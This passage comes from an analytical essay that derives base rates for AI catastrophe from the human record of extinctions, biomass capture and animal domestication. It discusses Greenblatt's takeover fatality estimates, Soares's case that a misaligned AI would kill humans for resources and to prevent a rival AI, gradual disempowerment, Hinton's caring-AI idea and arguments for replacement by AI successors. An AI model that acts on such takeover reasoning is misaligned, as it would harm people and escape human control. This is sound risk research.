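The study uses six reference classes, among them product defects, past inventions and threats such as asteroids. It gives the most weight to what happened to other species when a much more capable one appeared. Across the six classes, its priors range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, and from 5 to 60 percent for control of resources. It describes the exercise as rough and doesn't present the numbers as final.

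### From extinct mammals to a prior

The table gives three of his extinction measures. Megafauna are large animals, usually above about 44 kilograms, and a genus is a group of closely related species.

| Outcome | Human record | Average per great ape species or genus | Average per primate species or genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species lost after people arrived | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera lost after people arrived | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
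| Mammal species projected to go extinct within a century | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.035% |

In the first column of figures, AI takes the place of humanity, and humanity takes the place of a typical large mammal. The other two columns adjust for the fact that humans are not the only clever animals. Humans are one of eight great ape species, and as far as Freitas-Groff could tell, the other seven have never driven another species to extinction. A great ape species picked at random has a 1 in 8 chance of being *Homo sapiens*, and a megafauna species picked at random has a 1 in 2 chance of having died out after people arrived. The chance of both is 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. With 450 primate species in place of eight great apes, it falls to 1 in 900, or about 0.1 percent. For genera, he divides by 4 and 72 instead of 8 and 450.

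The undivided figure is an estimate of what happens when a species as capable as humans appears, while the divided figures are estimates for any fairly clever species. He includes all primates because many use tools and have large frontal lobes. But the 450 species also include lemurs and marmosets, which are much less capable than the AI people fear.

He then took a weighted average of these measures and several others. For extinction within fifty years, the arithmetic mean is 6.69 percent and the geometric mean, which he calculates from odds, is 0.52 percent. The geometric mean is lower because very small figures pull it down much further. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50 percent and 0.11 percent is about 25 percent, but their geometric mean is about 3 percent.

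A later table in the same document gives 8.24 and 0.91 percent for the same two means. The arithmetic means for extinction at any time differ by almost the same ratio (8.91 and 11.0 percent), so the discrepancy probably comes from the weights or the list of measures. This discrepancy matters less than the choice between the two kinds of mean, which changes the answer roughly tenfold.

The fifty-year limit requires an assumption about how to measure time. In their first fifty years humans presumably drove nothing to extinction, so the rate in calendar time is about zero. Freitas-Groff gives some weight to that answer. He gives the rest to measuring time in computations, because AI could do as much thinking in fifty years as humanity has in its whole history.

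### What the megafauna figures cover

The 50 percent figure is useful only if people caused the losses, and the evidence for that is good. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) compared losses of large mammals country by country and found that the severity of the losses followed the spread of humans and their relatives. A review, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, reports severe losses where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive and milder ones in Africa and southern Asia, where humans had long been evolving. If long exposure protected the animals there, the comparison looks worse for people, because they have no long history with superhuman AI.

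The losses were slow by human standards. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* estimates that Australia's megafauna disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived. It also estimates that about 65 percent of megafauna genera were lost worldwide, close to the 67 percent in the table.

The extinctions were also confined to large animals. Lister's *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction* (2011) contrasts them with the great mass extinctions, which killed 75 to 90 percent of species across many groups of animals and plants. Most adult humans are heavy enough to count as megafauna, but a species with eight billion members on every continent should be harder to wipe out than most large animals were.

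The rate is much lower for a wider group of species and a later period. *Circling the drain* reports that slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species have gone extinct, at least in the wild, over the past 520 years. That is about 1 percent of some 70,000 species, though other extinctions must have gone unrecorded. So even when we count only extinctions, the rate under human dominance ranges from 1 to 67 percent, depending on the group and period.

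Switching from extinction to abundance raises the rate again. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses the genomes of 139 surviving species to reconstruct their past numbers. It finds that 91 percent of them declined, and estimates that the total abundance and biomass of megafauna fell by 92 to 95 percent over 50,000 years. If half of all megafauna species died out and 91 percent of the rest declined, more than 95 percent fared badly by the abundance measure. Freitas-Groff's extinction measure counts every surviving species as a success, however few individuals remain.

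### Shares of land and biomass

For takeover, the study uses the shares of resources that humans have captured. People use about 50 percent of the world's land. By its figures, people or their domesticated animals make up 4 percent of animal biomass and 0.016 percent of all biomass. Freitas-Groff again adds versions divided by the numbers of great apes and primates. The fifty-year arithmetic mean is 5.99 percent, more than 400 times the geometric mean of 0.014 percent.

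Much of that spread comes from the choice of denominator. People and livestock make up about 95 percent of mammal biomass, by the estimates described earlier, but only a few percent of all animal biomass.

| Denominator | Share made up of people and livestock | Divided by 8 | Divided by 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mammals | 95% | 12% | 0.2% |
| All animals | 4% | 0.5% | 0.009% |
| All living things | 0.016% | 0.002% | 0.00004% |

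Changing the denominator from mammals to all animals cuts the answer by a factor of nearly 24, although people have taken the same amount in both cases. Changing it again to all living things cuts the answer by another factor of 250.

The 4 percent is uncertain but in the right range. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* estimates that insects and other land arthropods weigh about as much as people and livestock together, and that marine arthropods, mostly crustaceans, weigh about ten times as much as land arthropods. People and livestock can therefore be at most about a twelfth of the total, or 8 percent, because the total also includes fish and worms.

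A narrow denominator seems better for this purpose. Cattle eat grass that wild grazers could have eaten, so their share of mammal biomass partly reflects what those grazers lost. Shrimp in the open ocean never competed with cattle. Including them lowers the rate, but not because people decided to leave them alone. For AI, the relevant total would be the land, energy and other resources that humans need, not everything in the universe that an AI might leave untouched.

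Livestock can also count as a gain or a loss, depending on the measure. By abundance, 1.5 billion cattle are a success for cattle, but Freitas-Groff's calculation counts them as part of what humans took from other species. Measuring the total weight of all large land mammals, including people and livestock, might show no loss. Manzano and colleagues cite an estimate that this weight has grown about 4.5-fold since before the megafauna extinctions, though they warn that the early figure is very uncertain.

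### The Living Planet Index

Freitas-Groff's highest figure for a recent change is the Living Planet Index's 69 percent average decline in wild vertebrate populations since 1970. The index's newest edition, in WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026*, gives an average decline of 73 percent between 1970 and 2022, across 35,803 populations.

The 73 percent figure is an average decline in wildlife populations, and people often misread it. Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* that it doesn't mean that 73 percent of animals have disappeared, that 73 percent of species are declining or that any particular number has gone extinct. Half of the populations shrank, 43 percent grew and 7 percent were stable.

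The index is a kind of geometric mean of proportional changes, so a small population that collapses can outweigh a large one that grows. Suppose one population falls from 100 animals to 1 while another rises from 10,000 to 11,000. If both have equal weight, the average decline is about 90 percent, yet the total number of animals has gone up by 9 percent. (The real index gives some populations more weight than others.)

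Researchers added populations to the data and, from 2024, left out non-native species, which shifted the whole trend line. The rise in the reported loss from 69 percent in the 2022 edition to 73 percent in 2024 and 2026 therefore does not mean a further loss of four percentage points.

The index is a poor measure of takeover because it isn't a share of anything that people captured. Updating it from 69 to 73 percent would hardly change the study's means. A forecaster could instead use the share of populations in decline, but that would be 50 percent, and it would treat a slight decline and a near-total collapse as the same outcome.

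### Chimpanzees, other humans and invasive species

Dividing the human record by eight makes sense if AI might turn out more like a chimpanzee than a human. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Greater intelligence is not enough for control. He adds that human power over other species has limits, and that intelligence may not best explain that power, since a lone human who had learned nothing from others would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

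His example gives good reason to doubt that every gap in intelligence leads to domination. It is less reassuring about the systems Carlsmith has in mind, which would outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, engineering, military strategy and persuasion. Those are among the abilities that gave humans power and that chimpanzees lack. For such systems, the human record as a whole seems the better starting point, though people can try to shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees had no influence over human evolution.

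A reader of Freitas-Groff's study suggested in the comments that other human species are a closer comparison than mammoths or lions. *Homo sapiens* needed much the same things as those species, and AI may compete with people more directly than people compete with elephants. Freitas-Groff, who had already considered this, replied that of about 18 species in the genus *Homo*, perhaps one, the Neanderthals, died out because of *Homo sapiens*, and that climate change seemed a more likely cause for most of the others. One in 18 is about 6 percent, which is close to his arithmetic mean, but he thought the evidence was too unclear to include.

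The denominator of the 1 in 18 is also a problem, because some of those species, such as *Homo habilis*, died out long before *Homo sapiens* existed, so they aren't evidence of what happens when the two meet. If only five overlapped with our species, the rate would be 20 percent if *Homo sapiens* contributed to one extinction and 100 percent if it contributed to all five. He also excludes species that disappeared by interbreeding. That is reasonable if the concern is that everyone dies, but a species absorbed into another has still lost its separate existence, as may be happening to wild junglefowl now.

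*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that AI is more like an invasive species than a predator. A predator depends on its prey, so it loses something if the prey disappears, but developers are designing AI to do what humans do, much as an invasive species moves into a native species' niche. When the invader has large advantages, the native species tends to end up with a diminished role, "if it survives at all".

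In Freitas-Groff's figures, each mammal predator that people introduced to an island raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by only about 0.6 percentage points, and introduced herbivores did not raise it. But this is a weak test of Bengio's argument, because rats and cats harm birds mainly by eating them, not by taking over their role. A proper test would follow native species after a close competitor arrives and record declines as well as extinctions. Freitas-Groff also notes that the theory that two similar species can't coexist has little empirical support, which is some evidence against Bengio's argument.

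Widening the class of species can also make the rate much lower. People have never tried to destroy plankton or jellyfish, and they have good reasons to protect bees. If every species that people ignore counts as a good outcome, bad outcomes become rare. But being ignored is safe only for species that don't need what the dominant power is using. Many rainforest animals, for example, have suffered because people cleared the forest they needed.

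### Whether any past cases are close enough

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to look for a better class of animals. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that human extinction from AI is too unlike anything in the past for a base rate to mean much. The main uncertainties are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it, and we can't learn either from animal extinctions. They accept that past cases can offer qualitative insights, but don't think they can provide probabilities precise enough to justify costly policies.

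Freitas-Groff anticipated part of this objection. He agrees that superhuman AI is unprecedented, but thinks a set of imperfect reference classes is a better starting point than intuition alone, and that using them at least shows which comparisons a high or low estimate depends on. His tables show this well, but they don't address the point about control, because every species in the megafauna figures had already met humans whom nobody controlled.

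The animal record is more useful for estimating the chance of extinction once people have lost control of superhuman AI. A forecaster must estimate the chance of losing control from other evidence. Suppose that estimate is 20 percent. If extinction follows in half of such cases, as it did for megafauna species, the overall chance of extinction is 10 percent. If it follows in 6 percent of cases, the overall chance is 1.2 percent.

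Even the step from loss of control to catastrophe is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions the argument that loss of control could end in human marginalization or extinction, based on the threat humans pose to other species. It adds that the result need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. But a virus doesn't plan, so it is a weak comparison for an AI that pursues goals.

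### A rate based on welfare

None of Freitas-Groff's species measures concerns welfare or freedom. Chickens count as unharmed under his extinction measure, and they appear in his takeover figures only as part of the biomass that humans control.

To calculate a welfare-based rate, researchers would need a list of species under human power, an estimate of how well their members live, and a level below which a life counts as bad. They would also have to choose whether to count species or individuals. In the earlier scores for dogs, American horses, mountain gorillas and chickens, only chickens fell below 3 out of 10 for welfare, so the rate by species is 25 percent. But there are about 27 billion poultry, most of them chickens, and at most about a billion dogs, while the horses and gorillas hardly affect the total. If all the poultry are counted as chickens, the rate by individuals is about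 96 percent.

The rate by individuals also depends on whether wild birds are counted. If there are 300 billion of them and all live acceptably, including them lowers the rate to about 8 percent, but nobody knows whether they do live acceptably.

Those four animals are in the comparison because good evidence about them survives, so they can't supply a real base rate. That would require a random sample of dominated species. Researchers could use the Welfare Footprint Institute's method to estimate time in pain for the farmed species, since farmers and vets have documented many of the harms. But most of the sample would be wild, and time in pain is much harder to estimate for wild animals.

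The rate would also need a baseline. Researchers could compare a wild species with its own condition before people affected it, if they could reconstruct that condition. For farm animals, they would have to decide what level of welfare counts as zero.

A narrower rate is more realistic. For the species that people farm in large numbers, researchers could estimate what share of the animals spend much of their lives in serious pain. This would show how a dominant power tends to treat animals it keeps for their products. It would be a good guide to how AI would treat people only if AI had some similar use for them.

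### A rate based on freedom

AI could control most resources while people still decided what it did with them, so a takeover would not necessarily mean a loss of human freedom. Freitas-Groff made this point when a reader asked about autonomy. He guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10 percent of the future, choosing that figure as a rough midpoint between the likelihood of extinction and how much AI would influence the future.

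One freedom-based rate is easy to estimate if domestication is the test for losing self-direction. People have domesticated only a few dozen of the roughly 6,500 mammal species, so fewer than 1 percent of species have lost it. But domesticated mammals weigh about 700 million tonnes and wild ones about 60 million, so animals whose owners largely direct their lives make up about 92 percent of nonhuman mammal biomass.

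Measuring freedom as non-domination gives a much higher rate of catastrophe across species. Hendrycks writes that the survival of tigers and gorillas now depends entirely on people, and warns that AI could disempower humans in the same way. By that standard, most large land animals have already lost their freedom, including gorillas that choose their own food and companions. A forecaster who counted this as catastrophe would start from a base rate near 100 percent.

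That figure depends partly on which species are listed. A list of dominated species leaves out every species that stayed independent, so it can't show how often a species becomes dominated. To show that, the list would have to include every species that has lived alongside a much more capable one, whatever happened next. Mice living near chimpanzees would then count as a weaker species that kept its independence.

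Researchers could build a list like this for a limited group, such as large mammals on each continent before and after people arrived. For each species, they could record whether people took over its range, began to control its breeding or gained the power to wipe it out. The first two leave physical evidence, including abandoned habitat and changes in bones and DNA. The third is harder to date, because hunters may have had the power to wipe out a species for centuries before its numbers fell.

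## What each measure says about human futures under AI

A base rate for AI catastrophe depends on which futures count as catastrophic. If people lost their dominant position, they might die out, survive in small numbers, or stay as numerous as they are today in conditions anywhere from miserable to excellent.

### Six futures

Suppose that AI becomes the dominant power. Most of what people hope for or fear then falls under one of six outcomes:

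- Extinction: every human dies, and nothing that thinks or feels takes their place.
- Replacement: humans as we know them disappear, but AI systems or altered descendants carry on civilization.
- Small preserve: AI keeps 10 million people in a protected part of the Earth, much as people keep mountain gorillas.
- Comfort without control: eight billion people have good food, medicine and company, but AI makes every important decision.
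- Mass misery: eight billion people spend most of their lives in pain or distress and can't change that.
- Self-government: eight billion people run their own affairs on Earth, while AI uses nearly all the resources beyond it.

The table's scores for these futures use the same ten-point scale as the animals' scores, with humanity today as the baseline. They are again rough judgments. The higher figure for replacement applies only if the successors count as human.

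| Future | Count | Biomass | Welfare | Freedom | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | Nobody to measure | Nobody to measure | 0 |
| Replacement | 0 or 10 | 0 or 10 | Unknown | Unknown | 0 or 10 |
| Small preserve | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Comfort without control | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Mass misery | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Self-government | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

A human population could score the same on count, biomass and lineage whether its people were comfortable, miserable or self-governing. A guarantee that humanity will survive in large numbers therefore does not ensure that people will be comfortable or govern themselves.

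Mass misery has the same scores as chickens. With equal weights, it averages 6.0 and the small preserve averages 3.4, though few people would choose mass misery over life on the preserve. When welfare gets half the weight, the preserve scores higher, with 4.8 against 4.1.

The choice between comfort and self-government is closer. An AI that managed everything might well look after people better than they look after themselves, so comfort scores higher on welfare. Self-government leads by 8.6 to 7.8 when the measures are weighted equally, but comfort leads by 8.25 to 8.0 when welfare gets half the weight.

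Extinction has no welfare score because nobody would be left to fare well or badly. On the total view, though, an empty future has zero welfare, which is better than billions of miserable lives and worse than billions of good ones. Biomass has a different problem if digital minds replace humans. Software weighs nothing, so a trillion digital minds would score zero even if they counted as human.

### Deaths and extinction after a takeover

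Published estimates mostly concern deaths. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt supposes that misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict badly with what their developers intended, have seized effectively all power. He guesses that about 50 percent of the people alive at the time would die, on average across the possible outcomes, and that there would be about a 25 percent chance of human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

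Greenblatt considers three causes of death:

- The takeover itself: killing many people might help AIs win or keep power, and failed attempts along the way could also kill many. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, he expects this to kill about 25 percent of people, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.
- Industrial growth: AIs that expanded as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. He expects this to kill about 30 percent of people, with a 15 percent chance of extinction.
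- A wish to kill or transform people: training might leave AIs with strange preferences about humans in particular. He puts the chance of many deaths from this at 8 percent and of extinction at 4 percent.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the overall expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 percent.

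These figures are well below 100 percent mainly because keeping people alive would take an AI little time and few resources. Greenblatt estimates that it would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people very slightly might accept that. It might also spare them because some other powerful being, such as an alien civilization, would reward it for doing so. He puts the chance of at least a small motive of this kind at 85 percent, and the chance that a small motive would fail to protect people at about 20 percent, for example because AIs in an industrial race might be unable to accept even a short delay. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

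Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that an AI indifferent to people would kill them because it could use the energy in living things and sunlight. It would also, he says, have a reason to remove a species that had just built one superintelligence and might build a rival. He compares people with horses, whose numbers collapsed after the car arrived. He suggests that cows survive largely because people can't yet turn a cow's matter into something they would find more useful. He accepts that the remaining horses exist because some people like having them around, and that an AI that liked people would spare them too. But he thinks making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as giving it the right goals altogether.

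One reply to his post points out that a slight motive would have to achieve very little. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature or on honoring gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

An AI with a slight motive to preserve humans might still not protect the people now alive. Soares suspects that an AI that cared a little about something like humans would build an improved imitation of them. Even a tiny share of the AI's resources could also be too much for a slight motive to justify, since a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy. Similarly, a developer who would pay a dollar to save a tree won't necessarily give up a million-dollar plot for it, even if a million dollars is a tiny part of his wealth.

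Both sides accept that keeping humans alive would take only a small share of the resources an AI could reach. They disagree about the motives of systems that nobody has built, and the animal record is little help in settling that. People now pay to protect gorillas, but half of all megafauna species, double Greenblatt's 25 percent, died out long before anyone thought of protecting them.

His two headline figures also measure different things. The 50 percent is about the number of people now alive, and the 25 percent is about the human lineage. Suppose one forecaster sees an even chance that everyone dies or nobody does, and another is certain that exactly half of all people will die. The expected share of people who die is 50 percent in both forecasts, but the chance of extinction is 50 percent in the first and zero in the second.

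Neither figure covers how the survivors would live. The ways of keeping people alive that use the fewest resources might be unpleasant. For example, an AI could destroy the biosphere and house the remaining humans in a shelter. Preserving the Earth might take up to a billionth of the AI's resources, while keeping people only as uploads, or digital copies of their brains, might take a trillionth. Greenblatt says survivors would be disempowered in any case, and some could suffer outcomes as bad as death or worse.

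He counts a few losses of freedom as deaths. If an AI rewired everyone's brains without their informed consent so that they approved of it, he would class those people as dead, although a census would still include them among the living. He also counts uploading as death unless the person would accept it on reflection.

### Lost potential

A definition of catastrophe based on deaths leaves out comfortable captivity, but the most widely used definition can include it. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". This definition measures loss against what could have happened rather than against humanity's present state.

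Bostrom uses an example from Derek Parfit to show how much extinction matters. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people is far worse than peace, but Parfit thought the difference between killing 99 percent and killing everyone was much greater, because only killing everyone ends human history. Bostrom roughly estimates that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, there could be at least 10¹⁶ more human lives of normal length.

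By the same arithmetic, a preserve of 10 million people that lasted a billion years would contain about 10¹⁴ lives of a hundred years each. That is more than 12,000 times the number of people alive now, but only 1 percent of Bostrom's figure. The preserve could therefore count as a success compared with today's population and a catastrophe compared with what humanity might have achieved.

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes. The first is extinction. In the other three, humanity permanently stops developing, reaches the height of its technological power in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reaches it in good condition and is ruined afterward. A future in which billions of people live in comfort under AI control might belong to the flawed class, if running its own affairs was an important part of humanity's potential.

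Whether it belongs there depends on what counts as desirable, which Bostrom's definition deliberately leaves to a theory of value. His measure of severity makes it harder to include, because he describes a "crushing" harm to people as death or a permanent and drastic reduction in their quality of life. The harm to well-fed captives might not meet that standard if only their feelings count. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* fits their situation better, because its worst harms include any that radically reduce people's potential to live the kind of life they aspire to. Its examples are permanent enslavement and a life sentence in prison, which could reduce that potential even if the prison were very comfortable.

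### Losing control without a takeover

People might also reach comfortable captivity without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers, for example, can't ignore what those people want. As AI takes over more of the work, this dependence weakens, even if people vote and shop as before.

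Losses in one area can speed up losses in another. Companies that no longer need human workers have more money to influence laws, and AI systems that produce most of what people read and watch can change what voters ask for. Each step may look reasonable to those who take it, because replacing workers with faster machines saves money.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be comfortable but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they could struggle to meet basic needs. They compare people in such a world with cattle on an industrial farm. Horses after the arrival of the tractor may be a closer comparison, because a farmer needs his cattle, but nobody in this scenario would need human labor. People would depend on someone wanting to keep them for other reasons.

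Count, biomass and lineage could all stay the same throughout the relative form, so a forecaster who watched only those three would see no warning. Greenblatt's estimates also leave out much of this scenario, because he doesn't call it a takeover if AIs acquire power by paying people for it and mostly keep to the deal.

An obvious objection to accounts of gradual disempowerment is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that these accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding toward disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to form movements and countermovements, and countries to adopt AI at different speeds. People's beliefs about AI can also change what happens, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. The decline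 could therefore take different courses, or reverse, long before people lost control.

This makes a quiet decline less likely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Jedlička expects that the approach of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict. Kulveit and colleagues think people could notice the loss and still fail to stop it. Strikes and boycotts work by withholding something that others need, and they lose their force once machines can supply it. It therefore matters greatly when people object, because early on they still have work and money to withhold.

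### Care from an AI

If AI ends up in control, it might still look after people well. Hinton, who had compared people's future under AI to the life of a chicken, was somewhat more hopeful by the end of 2025. In June, his idea of a good outcome was still that people would be like a dim executive with a brilliant assistant. By December, according to Zhao (2025) in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he was calling that arrangement hopeless. He now proposed that developers build AI to care about people as a mother cares for her infant, and more than it cares about itself.

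Hinton gave two reasons why this might last. First, an AI could rewrite its own code and stop caring, but he thought it wouldn't want to. Most mothers, he argued, would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because that would hurt the baby. Second, if one AI mother did turn against people, the others could restrain it, which people could not do. He had held the view for only a few months, and he said everyone's ideas about the future of AI were guesses.

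In October 2026, at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, Hinton again urged developers to give AI an enduring concern for people, but questioned whether that concern would last in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). A news agency report of the same day, ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), contrasts the caring mother with a tiger cub that grows up and eats its owners. Hinton also does not think today's systems are close to his ideal. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that the systems' main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them.

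Hinton's argument about rewriting code has merit, because an agent that cares about something has a reason to keep caring about it. But the same reasoning would make a mistaken form of care just as durable. A mother who wanted her son to be safe above everything else would never let him climb a tree, and she would not want to change her mind. Developers would need to get the care right before the AI became too powerful to correct.

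On the five measures, the proposal looks most like comfort without control. A baby can get milk by crying, but it doesn't decide where it lives or what it will eat next year. Human mothers eventually raise their children to independence, but an AI could hardly raise people to its own level without turning them into something else. It could instead let people run their own lives, as a good parent does with grown children. That would be closer to self-government, but it would still fail the test of non-domination because the AI could take back their independence.

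In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College, Jones (2026) is more worried about what people would give up. His two dogs eat well, see a vet, play and do no work. Their ancestors were wolves that found food and warmth near human campfires, and he thinks AI could domesticate people in the same way, through comfort and convenience. In what he calls a dog's life under AI, groceries arrive without anyone ordering them, and sensors detect illness before symptoms appear. People make less effort, have fewer choices and come to depend more on the system.

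Jones also imagines both less and more dependent lives. A cat accepts help but can refuse it and leave. A reptile chooses freely within an enclosure someone else designed, while a bird is safe in a cage too small for its abilities. A fish stays healthy only while whoever runs the tank is kind and competent.

His own dogs are an unusually favorable case, since most dogs roam freely and even some pampered breeds are in poor health. Human welfare under domestication by AI could therefore be much worse than Molly's and Pippa's. The cat's freedom also lasts only as long as her owner allows it.

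Jones's alternative, which he calls human re-wilding, is to design AI that leaves people more choices, even inefficient ones. His team at Swansea University worked with older adults on a system that collects data about their homes. Many such systems alert relatives or carers when something looks wrong, but this one shows the data to the residents themselves, as heat maps, objects and stories that they can interpret as they like. The example shows that designers can sometimes offer help without taking control. But people can still unplug such tools, and Jones regards the fear of a superintelligent takeover as a distraction from more immediate dangers.

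Researchers can also test how an AI treats those weaker than itself. In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) propose a "Shepherd Test" based on how people treat animals. They write that an AI that passed would recognize and avoid the danger of domesticating humans by manipulating their preferences or restricting their autonomy. Their formula doesn't quite match this description, because to pass, an AI must score highly for controlling weaker agents, using them for its own goals and preserving itself, while its care for them must fall in a middle range. A chicken farmer who looks after the birds conscientiously might pass. The formula also scores the care the AI gives, but doesn't separately score how well the weaker agents live.

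### Where people differ from pets

The comparison with pets fails when the measure is freedom. Cochrane argues that most animals have no interest in freedom for its own sake because they cannot form and revise an idea of a good life. Most adult humans can, so the same argument implies that they would lose something under a keeper even if they felt perfectly well. Someone who thinks Molly and Pippa lack nothing can therefore still object to living as they do.

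The first generation under AI would also know what they had lost. A dog doesn't know about the wolves it descends from, but these people would remember elections, careers and arguments about how to run a city. Those memories could make them unhappy, so a measure of welfare would reflect some of their loss of freedom. Their grandchildren might not miss any of it. Welfare would then recover while freedom stayed low, and Cochrane would still say that the grandchildren were worse off.

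A keeper could go further and change what people are able to want. Breeders have already altered farm animals to suit farms, and an AI might alter people until they could no longer think about their own aims. Under Cochrane's argument, such people would have no interest in freedom, but it would still be wrong for the AI to impose the alteration on people who had that ability. The objection is harder to make for descendants who never had it, because they would not have existed in any other form.

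Schmidt's reason for giving animals choices was that their keepers don't know what the animals want. People can say what they want, so a keeper who listened would make fewer mistakes, which weakens the case for freedom as a means to welfare. But people, unlike pets, can also challenge a keeper's decisions, and they could in principle live under laws that bind the AI as well as themselves. Such laws would reduce domination only if people kept some means of enforcing them that the AI couldn't remove.

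The same abilities make people more dangerous to a dominant power than gorillas are, because people could build a rival AI. This is one of Soares's reasons for expecting an AI to kill them. In another reply under his post, a commenter argues that several superintelligent guards for every human would use a negligible share of an AI's resources. If that is right, an AI would have less reason to kill people, but it would watch the survivors more closely than people watch any gorilla.

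### Successors with good lives

Some utilitarians argue that it would be no loss in the long run if AIs with good lives replaced all humans. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nobody to build a civilization, but AIs that killed everyone could settle other planets and live well there. On the total view, a good life adds the same value whether it is lived by a human or an AI. Each human generation already dies and leaves the world to the next, and these utilitarians see replacement by AI as similar. They say that insisting on human heirs favors one's own species for no good reason. They accept that a violent replacement would be terrible for the people alive at the time.

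Bostrom partly agrees with them. He uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, because he sees no reason to think that what is worth preserving is limited to one biological species. He thinks the result might be very good if people changed themselves so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, and that permanently ruling out such a change could be an existential catastrophe. But he warns that a new intelligent species might lack the qualities people have reason to value, because intelligence may be necessary for a good future but is not sufficient.

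One reply is that AIs might feel nothing. A galaxy full of machines without experiences would have no welfare, so by that measure replacement would be the same as extinction. Hinton told Zhao that he believes AI is already conscious, though he added that most people disagree. Even if he is right, a conscious AI could have a bad life.

AIs might also care about things that people would find worthless, and neglect friendship, curiosity or play. Defenders of replacement answer that nobody knows this, and that an AI civilization could as easily be better than ours as worse. But people know from experience that human lives can be good, and they have no comparable evidence about AI lives. Replacement would also be permanent, so even someone who thinks successors might do better has a reason to wait for more evidence.

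The comparison with generations also has a weakness. Parents usually die of age or illness rather than being killed by their children, and they have some influence over what their children value. If AIs killed eight billion people, the successors' happiness would not compensate the dead. Person-affecting views give great weight to that loss and none to creating happy successors, so on those views a violent replacement is plainly bad. It would be much harder on those views to condemn a peaceful replacement, in which people had no more children.

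Some people would regret the end of humanity even if they thought it had harmed no one. Defenders of replacing humanity with AIs call this speciesism, but it need not involve ranking a human's pain above an AI's. It is hard to decide how much humanity's survival should count against a large gain in welfare.

It is also unclear what has to survive. Altered descendants could trace an unbroken line of parents and children back to people living now, as the broiler can to the junglefowl, but AIs could not, although they learned much of what they know from human writing. Greenblatt wouldn't count it as extinction if people made an informed choice to turn themselves into very inhuman beings, but he would if an AI forced the same change on everyone. On his definition, two futures with identical inhabitants can therefore have opposite scores for lineage, depending on how free people were when they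 changed.

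## Suffering risks and the comparison with factory farming

Extinction is the worst possible outcome for humanity when measured by population or survival of the lineage, because neither measure can fall below zero. Welfare can be negative, so a future with billions of people living under AI could be worse than one with no people if most of them had lives worse than no life at all. Researchers call the largest dangers of this kind suffering risks, or s-risks, and often compare them with factory farming.

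### What counts as a suffering risk

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, start from the common belief that some fates are worse than death. In a survey they cite, a majority of seriously ill hospital patients thought that relying on a feeding tube would be worse than dying, though such answers are about imagined conditions. Sotala and Gloor argue that a whole civilization could meet such a fate. They define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering so widespread that it would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history.

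Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, uses almost the same definition but separates severity, which is how bad an outcome is for each individual, from scope, which is how many individuals it affects. A fatal car crash is severe but small in scope. Daniel considers factory farming about as severe as an s-risk, but smaller in scope.

Definitions of s-risks differ in how they measure scale. The current (2019) version of *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), a Center on Long-Term Risk essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, compares the suffering with how much we should expect in the future, rather than with how much there has been. An event that caused a thousand times as much suffering as Earth has ever seen would be an s-risk compared with the past, but it might not be if the future will probably contain a billion times as much as Earth has seen anyway.

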